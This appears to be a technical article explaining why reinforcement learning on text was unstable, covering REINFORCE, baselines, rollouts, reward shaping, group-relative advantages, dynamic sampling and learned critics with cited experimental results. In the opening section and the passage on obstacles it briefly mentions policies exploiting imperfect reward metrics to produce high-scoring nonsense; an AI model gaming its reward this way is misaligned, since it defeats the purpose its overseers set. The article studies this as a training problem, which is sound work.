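# Why reinforcement learning on text was unstable and what made it work

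## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. It first became well known for its use in games and robot control. From the mid-2010s researchers also applied it to language models, which generate text, and it is now a standard stage in training chat assistants and models that work through mathematics and coding problems. Before 2022, reinforcement learning on text had a poor reputation. Some training runs never converged, others gained little over simpler methods, and some ended with models producing nonsense that scored well. These problems stem from how a language model produces text and from training it on scores instead of examples.

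### Supervised training and two complaints about it

A language model emits text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program then draws a token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the procedure until the model emits a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the text, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of the whole text is then a product of single steps:

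$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised training takes example texts $y^*$, usually written by people, and changes $\theta$ to make them more probable. It does so by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

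If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Each training step raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the logits of the other tokens, with the largest reductions for the most likely ones. Every position in every example provides such a correction, so the training signal is dense and fairly steady.

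By the mid-2010s researchers had two complaints about this procedure. The first was that the prefix $y^*_{<t}$ in the formula always comes from the human text. When the model generates, the prefix is its own earlier output, and a single odd word can put it in a context that training never covered. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias and warned that errors would accumulate as the model generated text. An earlier remedy mixed some of the model's own words into the training prefixes while keeping the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues showed that this can train the model to repeat a word. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so the model is trained to write it twice.

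Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the mismatch caused a limited loss of quality that did not grow with the length of the prefix, and suggested that language models may recover from their own mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion. It compared the total error over a text with what the average error per step would predict, and found that errors do accumulate. It also found that perplexity, the usual measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, does not capture this accumulation. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) studied small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. It compared a four-billion-parameter student's next-token predictions on its own contexts with its predictions on the teacher's, and found that errors built up quickly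 once the student was working from its own text. This result is probably the most relevant of the three to long chains of reasoning.

Even so, exposure bias is only an argument for training a model on its own output, which does not require a reward. In on-policy distillation, for example, the student model generates text and a stronger teacher model supplies the target at each token of that text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses this method to restore reasoning ability in heavily compressed models.

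The other complaint, which leads more directly to reinforcement learning, is that researchers trained models on cross-entropy but judged the results by other measures, and the two need not agree. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced one such measure for machine translation. It takes the shares of an output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in human reference translations, computes their geometric mean, and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is too short. *ROUGE* (2004) scores a summary by the word sequences and word pairs it shares with summaries written by people. The variant ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the summary.

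Both scores are counts over words in the finished text, so ordinary gradient training can't use them. A tiny change in $\theta$ shifts the probabilities slightly, but the score stays the same until a word in the most likely text changes, and then it jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the field around these same two problems, exposure bias and the mismatch between the training loss and the test metric.

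Training a model to raise one score can lower another, even a closely related one. On a task of writing headlines for news articles, Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward and raised the ROUGE-2 score from 13.01 under cross-entropy to 16.22. The same model's BLEU score was only 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the cross-entropy model and 9.32 for a model trained with BLEU as the reward. BLEU was also somewhat unsuited to being a reward, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each text. Papineni and colleagues meant it to be averaged over a whole test corpus and cautioned that scores on single sentences often differ from human judgment.

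### States, actions and rewards

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers recast generation as a sequence of decisions. The language model is the *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The *state* $s_t$ is the prompt together with the text so far, $(x, y_{<t})$. The *action* $a_t$ is the next token, so the action space is the entire vocabulary. Taking an action appends the token to the state. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the end-of-text token arrives and the finished text receives its score $R(x, y)$. Training looks for the parameters that maximize the expected score,

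$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

where the expectation runs over prompts and over texts that the policy itself generates. Such a setup is a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state contains everything that bears on what happens next. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, built a software library on this formulation, and *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out in nearly the same terms.

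Text generation is an unusual decision process because the effect of each action is known in advance. The next state is the old one with a token added, whereas a robot has to discover how the world responds to its movements. There is also no reason to prefer early rewards to late ones, so practitioners normally omit the discounting that is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

These peculiarities allow a coarser description, in which the whole text is a single action, chosen once in response to the prompt and scored immediately. This is called the *bandit* view, after the slot machine, where each round is one pull of the lever followed by a win or a loss. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that this view suits language models better, because only a finished text earns a real reward. *RAPID* (2025) adopts it for training on mathematics and coding problems,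 where the reward can be one for a correct final answer and zero for a wrong one.

The objective $J(\theta)$ is the same whether each token or the whole text counts as an action, because the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The two views differ in how finely a training method can assign credit. If each token is an action, the method can credit some tokens and blame others in the same text, provided it can judge unfinished texts, whereas under the bandit view, which treats the whole text as one action, every token gets the same credit. The bandit view fits less well when a model holds a conversation or calls outside tools during training, since the user or the tool then adds text that the model did not choose. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such multi-turn settings can count as longer decision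 processes.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The remaining task is to find the slope of $J(\theta)$ when $R$ has no usable slope of its own. For a fixed prompt, write the expected reward as a sum over all possible texts and differentiate:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
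&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the fact that the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. In the third, the sum becomes an average over texts drawn from the policy, and the logarithm of a product becomes a sum over tokens. We can't list every possible text, but we can estimate the average by sampling a few, scoring them, and averaging the bracketed quantity. $R$ is only a multiplier and never needs differentiating, so it can be BLEU, a person's rating, or the output of a program that checks answers.

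*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE for networks whose outputs are partly random. The name is an acronym for the update rule, which is the product of a step size, the reward minus an offset, and the gradient of the log-probability. The paper also covers the case where a single reward arrives after many steps, as in text generation.

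The offset is the *baseline* $b$, a reference score that training subtracts from the reward. It may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled text. Subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

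A well-chosen baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. If a policy's texts all score between 0.7 and 0.9, training without a baseline raises the probability of every sampled text, including mediocre ones, and only averaging over very many samples separates the better texts from the worse. With a baseline of 0.8, training raises the probability of the better texts and lowers that of the worse ones from the start. Williams's analysis gave no grounds for choosing among baselines. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes a popular current choice, the average reward of the other texts sampled for the same prompt.

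Ranzato and colleagues pointed out how close the result comes to supervised training. Let $o_t$ stand for the logits at step $t$ and $\mathbf{1}(y_t)$ for a vector with a one at token $y_t$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradients of the two losses with respect to the logits are

$$\text{supervised: } \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}(y^*_t)$$

$$\text{REINFORCE: } (R - b)\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}(y_t)\right]$$

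The bracket in the lower line is the supervised gradient with the model's own sampled token in place of the correct one, so REINFORCE is supervised training on the model's own samples, weighted by reward minus baseline. For example, if a sampled token had probability 0.2, a supervised step with that token as the target would raise its logit by an amount proportional to 0.8. REINFORCE would raise the logit by an amount proportional to 0.4 if the text scored 0.5 above the baseline, and lower it by the same amount if the text scored 0.5 below. In principle, this removes both exposure bias, because the model now trains on its own prefixes, and the mismatch with the test, because the reward is the test metric itself.

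### Advantage and KL divergence

Two further quantities recur throughout the subject. The *advantage* measures how much better a token did than expected. Let $V(s_t)$, the value of a state, be the average final reward if the policy carries on writing from there, and let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the same average once token $a_t$ is in place. Then

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Adding a token leads to a known next state and brings no reward until the text ends, so the advantage of any token before the last is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in expected reward that the token causes. Suppose half of all continuations of a partial solution to an equation reach the right answer, but only a tenth do after a misplaced minus sign. The minus sign then has an advantage of −0.4. Over a whole text, the advantages add up to $R(x,y) - V(x)$, the final reward minus the reward expected from the prompt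 alone. This is also the advantage of the entire text on the bandit view, so the token-level view divides the same total among the tokens. According to Lambert, weighting each token by its advantage gives the least noisy gradient theoretically possible, provided the advantage can be computed accurately. For real texts, $V$ is unknown and has to be estimated.

The *KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In language-model training the comparison is usually between the current policy and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which training began:

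$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference assign the same probability to every text, and it grows as the policy favors texts that are unlikely under the reference. The logarithm again splits into a sum over tokens, so one can estimate the divergence from sampled texts by adding up the log-ratios of their tokens. A token with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the sum. Many systems subtract a multiple of this sum from the reward as a KL penalty.

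### Three obstacles and a short history

This mathematics already existed when researchers applied it to text, and it did not make training work. One obstacle was that a whole text receives a single reward. Supervised training corrects each token separately, while REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, so the probabilities of good and bad choices within a text rise or fall together.

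The size of the action space also made learning difficult. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sequences, and a policy can learn only from those it samples. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random start. Later models had even larger vocabularies, with about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and 32,000 for Google's T5. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that such large action spaces were a core cause of instability. Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that the size matters much when training starts from a well-trained model, because such a model puts nearly all its probability on a handful of tokens at each step.

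The reward is also a problem, because it is a proxy for what people want and a policy can exploit it. Ramamurthy and colleagues observed that it is easy to find nonsense that an imperfect neural metric rates highly, and a training method that searches for high scores will tend to find it.

The rewards have changed considerably since 2015, when Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and ROUGE-2 for headlines, translations and image captions. Their method, MIXER, started from a model trained by cross-entropy. In 2019, by Lambert's account, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* introduced much of the modern vocabulary, including the reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two texts people prefer. Work on summarization followed in 2020. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its instruction-following model, with PPO, an algorithm that uses clipping to limit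 how far one update can usefully move a token's probability. OpenAI used the same general recipe for ChatGPT later that year. From 2025, after OpenAI's o1 and with DeepSeek's R1, attention moved to reasoning models and to rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct numerical answer or code that passes its tests. Lambert says this area now accounts for most of the innovation in the later stages of model training.

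## One reward for a whole text

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. REINFORCE doesn't solve this problem within a text, because it applies the same multiplier to every token. Suppose a model writes a forty-line solution to a mathematics problem, drops a minus sign in line 38 and gets the wrong answer. With a reward of zero and a baseline of 0.5, training lowers the probability of every token in the solution, including those in the 37 correct lines before the mistake. Another solution may include unnecessary steps and still reach the right answer, in which case training makes those steps more likely.

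These misplaced updates cancel out over many samples. A sound step occurs more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, so its probability rises on average. But this takes a lot of samples, and a small artificial example shows exactly how many.

### Noise and length

Take a text that consists of $T = 100$ independent two-way choices. Each choice has one correct option, which the policy picks with probability 1/2, and the reward is the share of choices it gets right. Let $c_i$ be 1 if choice $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, so that $R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the logit in favor of the correct option. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta_i$ is $c_i - \frac{1}{2}$, so one sampled text gives the gradient estimate

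$$g_i = (R - b)\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The average of this estimate is the signal, and it is the same for every baseline $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i] = \mathrm{Cov}(R, c_i) = \frac{1}{4T} = 0.0025$$

$R$ is close to 1/2 in every sample, so without a baseline $g_i$ is roughly +0.25 or −0.25. This noise is a hundred times the signal. Averaging over $N$ texts divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$, so it takes about $100^2 = 10{,}000$ texts to reduce it to the size of the signal. With the mean reward of 1/2 as baseline, the standard deviation of $R - b$ is only 0.05 and that of $g_i$ is about 0.025. The noise is then ten times the signal, so about 100 texts are enough.

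The remaining noise comes from the other 99 choices. If a scorer could grade each choice separately, choice $i$ would get a reward of $c_i/T$. With a matching baseline of $1/(2T)$, the estimate becomes $(c_i - \frac{1}{2})^2/T$, which equals $1/(4T)$ whichever option the policy picked, so a single text gives the exact gradient.

| Reward credited to one choice | Baseline | Texts until noise equals signal | For $T = 100$ |
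|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | None | $T^2 + T - 1$ | 10,099 |
| Whole text | Mean reward | $T - 1$ | 99 |
| That choice alone | Matching mean | No noise | 1 |

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient, and calls it the noise scale. The paper proves that, with a final reward between zero and one and no baseline, the noise scale grows at most in proportion to text length, provided the average gradient does not shrink as texts get longer. In the example it does shrink, because each choice moves the reward by only $1/T$, so the noise scale without a baseline grows with the square of the text length.

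Long reasoning texts have made this problem urgent again. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics and saw runs improve for hundreds of steps before the gradient surged and the scores fell sharply. They trace the surge to the variance of the gradient. The sum of the token gradients spreads out like a random walk as the text lengthens, and the final reward multiplies the whole sum.

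### Baselines without a learned critic

The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. After each text, the program might set $b$ to $0.99b + 0.01R$. This works well in the example, where every text has the same expected reward, but real prompts differ in difficulty. If the running average is 0.5 and the policy usually scores 0.9 on an easy prompt, training raises the probability of nearly everything the policy writes there, while on a hard prompt it lowers the probability of nearly everything. A better baseline has to depend on the prompt, so researchers usually trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward.

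Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) eliminated the second network in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. For each image, their model writes one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at every step, as the model would at test time. The greedy caption's score is the baseline. Training makes the sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy one and less likely if it scores lower. This requires generating one extra caption per image.

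They tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human captions. The reward was CIDEr, a score based on the word sequences that a caption shares with several human ones. The model scored 97.9 after cross-entropy training. REINFORCE raised the average score over four runs to 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical baseline. The 0.6-point lead over the learned baseline is small, though the standard deviations across runs were only 0.2 to 0.3.

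REINFORCE with no baseline achieved 12.5 of the 15.9 points gained, more than one would expect from the 100-choice example. Captions are short, and a trained model already puts most of its probability on a few words, so there was probably less noise for a baseline to remove. Rennie and colleagues had also stopped the cross-entropy training early to leave room for exploration, so further supervised training might have produced part of the gain.

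A greedy caption is usually better than a sampled one, so its score is a somewhat high baseline. In the first pass through the data, most samples scored well below it, and the gradient was noisier than with the learned baseline. Later in training, the greedy baseline gave the less noisy gradient. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy score with the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image and got better results with no extra computation. Both baselines are now used to train large language models. ReMax (2023) uses the score of the greedy answer, while most current systems use the average score of a group of sampled answers.

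Li and colleagues refined the group average by giving each position its own baseline. For a group of $N$ texts with final rewards $R^{(i)}$, it is

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_t^{(i)} R^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_t^{(i)}}$$

where $W_t^{(i)}$ adds up the squared gradient sizes of the tokens in text $i$ up to position $t$. Texts with large gradients contribute the most noise, so the baseline should lie closest to their rewards. Computing a separate gradient for every token would be too expensive. Li and colleagues therefore approximate each squared size by $1 - 2\pi(y_j) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The result is near zero for a token that the model was almost certain to choose. With four answers per prompt, the method matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut token use by more than 65%. It still can't locate a mistake, however, because the weights depend on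 the size of the gradients and carry no information about which tokens were good.

### Rollouts from partial texts

One way to judge a token is to see how texts turn out after it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, criticized MIXER, the method of Ranzato and colleagues, for treating every word as if it had earned the score of the whole caption. In their own method, the policy samples a caption, and then, after each word of it, completes the caption $K$ more times. The average score of these completions, called Monte Carlo rollouts, estimates the value of choosing that word:

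$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R\left(x,\; y_{<t},\, a_t,\, y^{(k)}_{>t}\right)$$

A small learned baseline estimates the reward expected before each word is added. For a picture of a fire truck, completions of "a red" might average a reward of 0.9 and completions of "a red bus" only 0.6, which gives "bus" an advantage of −0.3. The earlier words keep the credit from their own rollouts.

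In the 100-choice example, rollouts save effort at later choices, where less of the text remains to add noise. With an exact baseline for each prefix, noise equals signal at choice $i$ after $(T - i)/K$ texts. For the first choice with $K = 10$, that is about 10 texts, but each needs 10 completions, so the total is again about 100.

Liu and colleagues trained on a weighted mixture of caption metrics. On the COCO test server, the supervised model scored 0.947 on CIDEr and the model trained with rollouts scored 1.013. Their reimplementation of MIXER scored 0.924 at first, then 0.991 when they switched to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The optimizer therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two methods.

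The evidence on stability is stronger. Liu and colleagues had to run MIXER ten times with different settings to get its best result. Repeated runs with rollouts performed similarly to each other and converged faster than MIXER. Training with rollouts took about twice as long as supervised training. Human raters accepted 38% of the supervised model's captions and a significantly higher share of the rollout-trained model's.

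Rennie and colleagues tried a related idea, using the score of a greedy completion of the preceding words as the baseline for each word. They found no significant further gain. So for captions of around ten words, crediting individual words seems to make training faster and steadier without raising the final score much.

Assigning credit to individual steps can help more when the chain of reasoning is long. *VinePPO* (2024) returned to rollouts for mathematics problems, since a program can return a language model to any point in a solution by feeding it the partial text again. The method outperformed both PPO with a learned critic and methods that give every part of an answer the same credit. Its drawback is the extra computation, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts at $K$ completions for each position evaluated. The survey also warns that feeding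 the text back in may not restore exactly the state the model was in.

Restarting more selectively reduces the computation needed. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) restarts from saved prefixes and favors those from which the rewards vary most, because the outcome there is still open. On BabyAI, a set of simulated instruction-following tasks, this reached an average success rate of 48.2%, compared with 44.0% for choosing among the saved prefixes at random. Each average comes from three runs, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.3 points respectively, so the evidence for an advantage is only suggestive.

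### Scoring prefixes and discounting

Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE can grade an unfinished text, which provides intermediate rewards without extra sampling. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, scored every prefix and rewarded each token with the change in score:

$$r_t = R(y_{1:t}) - R(y_{1:t-1})$$

If the prefixes of a three-token text score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the tokens earn 0.2, 0 and 0.3. This is a form of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. Shaping can go wrong if a policy learns to collect the intermediate rewards and neglects the final one, but differences between prefix scores avoid this danger. When they are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

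$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = R(y_{1:T}) - R(\text{empty text})$$

The score of the empty text is a constant, normally zero. Shaping therefore changes every finished text's total reward only by that constant, and the policy that was best before shaping is still best. This holds even if the prefix scores predict the final score poorly, because any reward gained from a misleading prefix score is subtracted again at later steps. Bahdanau and colleagues took the principle from a more general result that Ng and colleagues published in 1999.

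The gradient becomes less noisy only if training weights each token by the rewards from its own position onward. Training can leave out the earlier rewards because the token can't affect them. The weight on token $t$ is then $R(y) - R(y_{1:t-1})$, so the score of the preceding prefix acts as a baseline. In the 100-choice example, this removes the noise from earlier choices but not from later ones. The method doesn't help when the reward comes from a program that checks final answers, because every prefix scores zero until the answer appears.

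Discounting reduces the noise from later choices by multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between zero and one for every step between the token and the reward. With shaped rewards and $\gamma = 0$, each choice in the example is credited only with its own result, which is the noise-free case in the table. This works because the choices in the example are independent. In real writing, an early word affects much of what follows, so discounting undercounts its effect on later rewards.

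If the only reward comes at the end, discounting shrinks the weight on early tokens whether they were good or bad. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 1,000-token answer receives about 0.00004 of the final reward. Discounting can also change which policy is best, because a positive reward is worth more when it comes sooner, which favors shorter texts.

### Prompts whose answers all score the same

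A baseline that averages over a group of answers removes the learning signal when every answer gets the same reward. Many reasoning systems since 2025 use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and usually dividing by the standard deviation. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The advantage multiplies the whole policy gradient, so that is zero too. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof and notes that only the KL penalty, where a system uses one, still acts on such a group.

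This happens often. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $k$ answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

If each answer has probability $p$ of being correct, a set of 16 answers to the same prompt is nearly certain to include both correct and incorrect ones at $p = 0.5$, but has only a 15% chance of doing so at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. As training proceeds, the policy answers more of its prompts correctly almost every time, so fewer of them contribute to each update.

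Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, responded with dynamic sampling. Their system generates 16 answers per prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%, four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. They added dynamic sampling last, so the eight-point gain measures its effect on top of the other changes and may not hold without them. Overall training time changed little because fewer training steps offset the extra sampling.

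*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested a simpler filter, which drops uniform groups from the loss without replacing them. On mathematics problems with an eight-billion-parameter model, this raised the estimated performance ceiling. So did permanently retiring prompts that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. But when the study removed components from its finished recipe one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. The benefit of a filter probably depends a good deal on the rest of the system.

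Groups with uniform rewards can also do harm if the loss contains other terms. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied and measured the gradients. The part from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed the same, so it dominated wherever rewards barely differed. These terms push in the same way on every prompt, and Wang and colleagues link them to reasoning that varies in wording but has little to do with the question. Training only on the prompts with the most reward variance improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL term also dominated when a model was trained on 190 problems it had either always or never solved in 512 attempts.

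Much of the work in 2026 has gone into making the filter cheaper, because dynamic sampling pays for complete answers that it then throws away. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, generate a group a few answers at a time. One right and one wrong answer settle the matter, since a mixed group stays mixed. After a run of identical results, a formula gives the chance that the group will still become mixed. Starting with no knowledge of the prompt's difficulty, that chance is 4/9 after four identical results out of a planned eight, and 1/9 after seven. The program abandons the prompt when the chance falls too low. Their tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks also included a method that predicts difficulty from a prompt's history:

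| Choice of prompts | Average accuracy | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 46.5% | 0.15 million |
| Predicted difficulty | 53.1% | 0.15 million |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0% | 0.63 million |
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 0.49 million |
| Early stopping and prediction | 54.9% | 0.21 million |

Dynamic sampling used four times as many answers as uniform sampling, so comparing those two rows can't separate the filter's effect from that of the larger budget. The prediction method achieved most of the gain with no extra answers, which shows that the larger budget wasn't needed for most of it. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise estimates difficulty before generating anything. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) recommends that such methods target prompts the model solves half the time, because these give the most pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

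Preferring prompts of medium difficulty has a drawback, because a model has the most to learn from the hardest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO's filter for this reason and samples more answers to hard prompts, so that a rare correct answer has a chance to appear. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that larger groups cut the rate of uniform groups by 17%, though about 5% of groups remained uniform after all its adjustments. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter and increases the advantage of correct answers on the hard prompts that pass it. Rare correct answers can also destabilize training. In experiments on hard problems, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that filtering out uniform groups reduced this instability but did not eliminate it.

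## Learned value functions and methods that drop them

Rollouts estimate the value of an unfinished text by finishing it several times, which takes a lot of computation. A critic, or value function, is a network that learns to predict the same quantity, so a single pass over a text gives an estimate at every position. $V_\phi(s_t)$ denotes the prediction at state $s_t$ of a critic with parameters $\phi$. The critic is usually another copy of the language model, with an output layer that produces one number instead of a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Developers discard the critic after training.

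The simplest way to train a critic is to let the policy write a text, score it, and move the critic's prediction at every position toward the final reward $R$. The mean reward minimizes the average squared error, so if three in ten continuations of a prefix succeed, the critic should learn to predict 0.3. In practice, a prefix of more than a few tokens rarely recurs, so the critic has to generalize from similar prefixes and can be wrong.

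### From a final reward to token advantages

The *temporal-difference error* at a token is the change in the critic's prediction, plus any reward that arrives at that step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

For text, $\gamma$ is normally 1 and $r_t$ is zero until the end. The value after the last token counts as zero, so the last error is the final reward minus the last prediction. If the critic were perfect, $\delta_t$ would be an unbiased estimate of the token's advantage. Since it isn't, most systems use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. GAE adds up the errors from the current token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

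$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 before the three successive tokens of a text, and the final reward is 0. The temporal-difference errors are then 0.1, −0.4 and −0.2.

| $\lambda$ | Advantage of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

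At $\lambda = 0$, the first token gets credit for raising the prediction, and the second gets most of the blame for the failure. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and each token's advantage is $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, so the first token also gets some of the blame.

Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but adds bias. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline. Its prediction at $s_t$ doesn't depend on the token the policy samples next, so a bad prediction adds noise but leaves the average gradient correct. At lower values, the critic's predictions partly replace the real outcome, which is called *bootstrapping*. This reduces the noise from later tokens, but errors in the predictions now bias the gradient, and averaging over more texts doesn't remove that bias.

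The critic's training target involves the same choice. It can be the final reward (a Monte Carlo target) or $r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})$ (a temporal-difference target). The temporal-difference target is less noisy, but it trains the critic on its own predictions.

### A critic for machine translation

Bahdanau and colleagues relied on the critic completely. Theirs predicts a value $\hat{Q}(a; y_{<t})$ for every word $a$ that could come next, and the policy, which they call the actor, follows the gradient

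$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} \hat{Q}(a; y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

REINFORCE learns only from the word it sampled at each step. The actor-critic formula covers the whole vocabulary, so it can raise the probability of a good word that the actor didn't choose. But it doesn't include the observed reward, so the actor learns which words are good only through the critic.

Bahdanau and colleagues gave the critic the reference translation as an input to make its task easier. The critic can use the reference because it is only needed in training, but the actor must also translate new sentences, which have no reference. In one example, the reference was "and there's one I want to talk about" and the actor had written "one of them i want to". The actor continued with "tell", while the critic gave its highest value to "talk".

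The training target for a sampled word was the temporal-difference target

$$q_t = r_t + \sum_a \pi'(a \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \hat{Q}'(a; y_{\le t})$$

where $r_t$ is the change in the prefix's BLEU score, the shaped reward described earlier. The primes mark slowly updated copies of the actor and the critic. If the critic supplied its own targets directly, every update would also move the target, and errors could feed on themselves. The copy, called the target critic, instead follows the trained critic by

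$$\phi' \leftarrow \gamma_\phi\, \phi + (1 - \gamma_\phi)\, \phi'$$

In the translation experiments $\gamma_\phi$ was 0.0001, so the delayed critic would take about 7,000 updates to close half of a fixed gap. A delayed actor, updated in the same way, generated the training texts. This was meant to weaken a second feedback loop, in which the actor learns from the critic while the critic learns from the actor's output.

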